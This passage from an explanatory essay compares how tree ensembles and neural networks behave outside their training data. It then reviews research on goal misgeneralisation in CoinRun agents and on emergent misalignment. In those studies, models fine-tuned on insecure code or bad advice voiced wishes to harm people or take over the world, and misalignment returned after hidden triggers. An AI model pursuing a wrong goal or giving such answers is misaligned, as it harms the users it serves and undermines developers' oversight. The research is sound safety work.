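A more useful property is that every state in a chosen region leads to another state in the same region. In that room, any deviation x between −1 and 1 becomes 0.95x if the correction is learned perfectly, so the room stays within the region at every later step. Nine control tasks in the 2026 competition, with two to six state variables, required proofs of this kind. These proofs depend on an accurate description of the physics, and the guarantee for the room does not cover a disturbance that pushes it outside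 the region.

### Does a bounded output favour trees?

Bounded outputs are a common explanation for why early forests kept running in climate simulations that crashed with neural networks. But engineers can give a network the same limits by clipping its output:

g(x) = min(30, max(3, f(x))).

For the spring, g always stays between 3 and 30 millimetres, as the forest does. The proof takes one line and holds for any network f.

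Clipping does not provide every guarantee that a forest does. A forest's predicted heights for the three water tanks always add up to 100, but a network's clipped predictions may not. If a network predicts heights of 80, 15 and 5, clipping each to between 10 and 60 gives 60, 15 and 10, which add up to 85.

An output can also be within its limits and still be dangerous. Suppose a motor is allowed to run at power levels from 1 to 5, but anything above 2 damages it when it is hot. A model that always chooses level 5 stays within the limits but damages the motor whenever it is hot. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* warns that limits on the output and robustness to noise are generally not enough to ensure safety.

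Engineers can verify a more specific rule, such as "if the temperature is above 80 degrees, the power is at most 2". One competition benchmark from Collins Aerospace contains rules of this form for networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last. For given ranges of inputs, the predicted lifetime must fall within an expected range.

Someone has to know enough about the untested region to write such a rule. For weights above 10, a verifier could prove that the constant prediction of 30 millimetres, the line that keeps rising and the line clipped at 57 all stay at or above 30. The real spring also stays at or above 30, with or without a stop, so the engineer cannot use the proof to choose between the predictions.

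## Do the findings carry over to language models and agents?

The findings carry over only in part. Training data also do not fully determine what a language model or an agent will do in a new situation. But whether a model's predictions stay flat or continue a slope outside the training data explains little about a system that writes text or takes actions. Such a system can handle a new situation competently and still pursue the wrong objective.

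### What changes

A language model is a neural network that takes in and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It scores every token on the list, converts the scores into probabilities as a classifier does, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Every probability lies between 0 and 1 for any prompt, so the output is always bounded.

This bound does not limit what a model can write. It can write "1,000,000 millimetres" as easily as "30 millimetres", and GPT-OSS-120B's wrong answers in TabularMath were often far from the correct values.

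Prompts are made from the same fixed list of tokens used in training, so you can't multiply a prompt by 100 as you could a weight or an income. A prompt can be longer than any in training, but what is new is usually the task or situation, such as an unusual request or an unfamiliar tool. This is more like a new combination of familiar inputs than a number beyond its training range.

For an agent, harm depends on what a whole sequence of actions does. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) cites a bound for agents that learn by imitating an expert. Suppose the agent picks a wrong action with probability at most ε in the situations the expert encounters, and each step costs at most 1. Over T steps, its expected cost can exceed the expert's by up to

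T² · ε.

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 over 100 steps, the upper bound on the extra cost is 10. If mistakes had no after-effects, it would be 0.1. The bound is higher in a closed loop because one early mistake can make the agent go wrong at every remaining step.

### Running past the coin

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in unfamiliar situations but pursues an objective that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with neural networks that played simple video games.

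The best-known example uses CoinRun, a game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such levels, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

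*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and measured how often the agent found the coin by accident. The trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline that only moved right, with random jumps.

Collecting the coin and running to the end earn the same reward in every training level, just as springs with and without a stop give the same readings up to a weight of 10. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the dangerous kind of shift as one where situations in which the two goals lead to different behavior are rare in training but common in deployment.

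A few such situations in training can help a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels, the agents missed it far less often. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

It can be hard to tell which wrong objective an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues let their CoinRun agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, and it kept moving right in all 114 cases. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave the highest values just before the wall. The agent's actions and its value estimates therefore suggested two different objectives, neither of which was to reach the coin.

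Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill. They compare the probability of an agent's path if the agent is pursuing some goal with the path's probability under an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, this method gave a 99.99 percent probability that an agent that went to the goal's old location was goal-directed. The probability was about 7 percent for an agent that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

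### Are trees exposed to shortcuts too?

A shortcut feature predicts the target well in training but is not what the designers meant the model to use. The game-engine texture that misled the roadside detector was one example. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) links shortcuts to spurious correlations in the data.

When several features fit the training data, a model's inductive bias determines which one it uses. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, so either colour or shape could have been the intended feature. When they then offered the agent a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time.

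Trees can learn shortcuts too. Suppose a tree is trained to predict which way a player should run to reach a coin, and half the levels are mirrored so that the player sometimes has to run left. The two features are which side of the player the coin is on and which side the end wall is on. In training, the coin is always beside the wall, but its side is recorded incorrectly 5 percent of the time. Only the wall separates the training examples perfectly, so a tree that can split on either feature splits on the wall and stops. If the coin and the wall are later on opposite sides, the tree predicts the direction of the wall.

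In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) observed a similar failure in a trained agent. They used a single decision tree to choose moves in a grid world where the goal and the lava never moved. The tree learned to follow the wall and not to step into lava. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After training on random positions, it solved the new levels.

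The tree's advantage was its readable rules, which let the researchers see the mistake before testing the tree and also make tree policies easier to verify. An ensemble of hundreds of trees would lose much of this advantage. Marton and colleagues write that less readable policies failed in the same way, but they give no numbers.

*Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal, 2024) provides the closest comparison of the two families. An instruction told the agents which of three coloured balls to pick up, and a red box was beside the correct ball, beside a wrong one, or absent. Boosted trees earned more reward than a neural network in all three cases, and the researchers conclude that trees resist spurious correlations better.

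However, reward alone cannot show which objective an agent pursued. The boosted trees also did better when the box was placed as in training, so part of their lead may reflect greater skill at the task. Fuhrer and colleagues estimated which inputs influenced each model's choice, but they show this for only one run, in which both models picked up the right ball. The trees also received each object's colour, type and state as a single category, whereas the network received them as separate values. This may have made it easier for the trees to recognise, say, a red ball.

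No known study compares which objectives tree ensembles and neural networks pursue under distribution shift. A fair test would give both the same information, train them to equal skill, and count which goal each one reaches when the goals no longer coincide. Without such a test, there is no basis for saying that either family is less prone to goal misgeneralisation.

### Narrow training with broad effects

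Developers often fine-tune a trained language model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow task could make a model behave harmfully on unrelated topics, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

The dataset used to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected after seeing results, and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. Some answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, although the training data contained no such statements.

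*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear in two controls, one using training on secure code and the other using training on insecure code requested for educational purposes. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect.

Narrow training can also change distant predictions in simpler models. Suppose a boosted model fits the spring table exactly, and an engineer adds one tree, with a learning rate of 1, trained only on new readings at weights of 9 and 10, both 5 millimetres higher than before. Every residual is 5, so the new tree has a single leaf and raises the prediction by 5 at every weight. The tree makes the same change everywhere, whereas training the language models on code changed answers that had nothing to do with code.

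*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice did not cause this. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect, so the model did not need examples of bad answers to copy.

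The effect is less consistent in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, using two random seeds for each. Only two became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. But size is not the only factor. In another study that Schreiber and Goldstein cite, a 32-billion-parameter model showed no effect from insecure code but gave misaligned answers about 42 percent of the time after training on medical data.

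*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also found high rates of misaligned answers on 168 prompts outside the training topic: 26.8 percent after training on bad medical advice, 34.5 percent after bad financial advice and 27.3 percent after bad sports advice. But in *Activation Oracles* (2025), where half of the training data was ordinary chat, only one of six models trained on bad advice in these fields became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18 percent.

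Training data can cause misalignment even when it contains no visibly harmful content. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment.

### Why it might spread, and how far the evidence goes

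One explanation is that the original training gives the model internal patterns for various characters, or personas, and that narrow fine-tuning strengthens a harmful one. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

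In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open models. They linked the patterns to web documents about villains and domination. Strengthening individual patterns produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. This is good evidence that such patterns can cause the behaviour, but it does not show that every case of emergent misalignment works this way.

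Another explanation is that fine-tuning erodes the safe behaviour that developers trained into the model. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, alignment declined more in models that were better aligned to begin with. But Wang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning produced about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o without safety training as in the version with it. Erosion of safety training cannot easily explain that result.

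The starting model also affects which questions get misaligned answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use the model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict how aligned its answers to individual questions would be afterwards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause of the broad misalignment as contested, and reports that measured rates change substantially with the judge and the threshold used to score the answers.

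The effect can sometimes be avoided or reversed. In five of the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein's open models became misaligned, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the new skill. Under adversarial prompts, however, one model that had been stopped early behaved much like its fully trained version. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage*, but the apparently rapid recovery in their experiments mostly disappeared when they controlled for response length.

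A repaired model may also behave badly, but only in certain contexts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites tests in which three mitigations reduced misalignment, but it reappeared after particular triggers, some of which were harmless prompts.

### Does a bounded output limit the harm?

The best evidence that the findings carry over is the climate simulation that kept running with a random forest but crashed with a neural network. Engineers can also limit the harm an agent does. If each action can do at most h units of harm and the agent can take at most n actions, the total harm cannot exceed n · h.

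That argument holds only if each action can do limited harm, and limiting the model's output does not ensure this. A command that deletes a company's records can be as short as one that lists them. The agent in CoinRun had only a few possible moves but could still use them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent pursuing the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an agent that has lost its skills can only cause accidents.

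Actions that each stay within a limit can also add up to a large total. An agent that may spend at most $100 per payment can still spend $100,000 in 1,000 payments. A $500 limit on the account's total spending would prevent this for any kind of model, but it would not stop the agent from sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

### Is an average response cautious?

With reward-predicting networks, Kang and colleagues' system abstained more often on unfamiliar images. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) applies a related idea to CoinRun, training an agent to recognise unfamiliar situations, stop acting and ask an expert for help.

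But abstaining was the best constant response only because Kang and colleagues had penalized wrong answers heavily. A language model that ignored its prompt would predict each token at its average frequency in the training text, producing a jumble of common words rather than a refusal. If it had been fine-tuned on insecure code, its typical response would be more insecure code. In CoinRun, the usual action is to move right, which can take the agent past the coin.

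Averaging can also produce an action that nobody recommended. If half the drivers in the training data steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, the average action is to drive straight into it.

Asking for help avoids these problems if the agent recognises that it needs help. A CoinRun level with the coin in a new place still looks much like a training level. In Langosco and colleagues' tests, the coin's presence did not significantly change the critic's value estimates, so a warning based on those estimates would probably have missed the change. Stopping can also do harm. An agent that halts after deleting an old file but before saving its replacement loses both.
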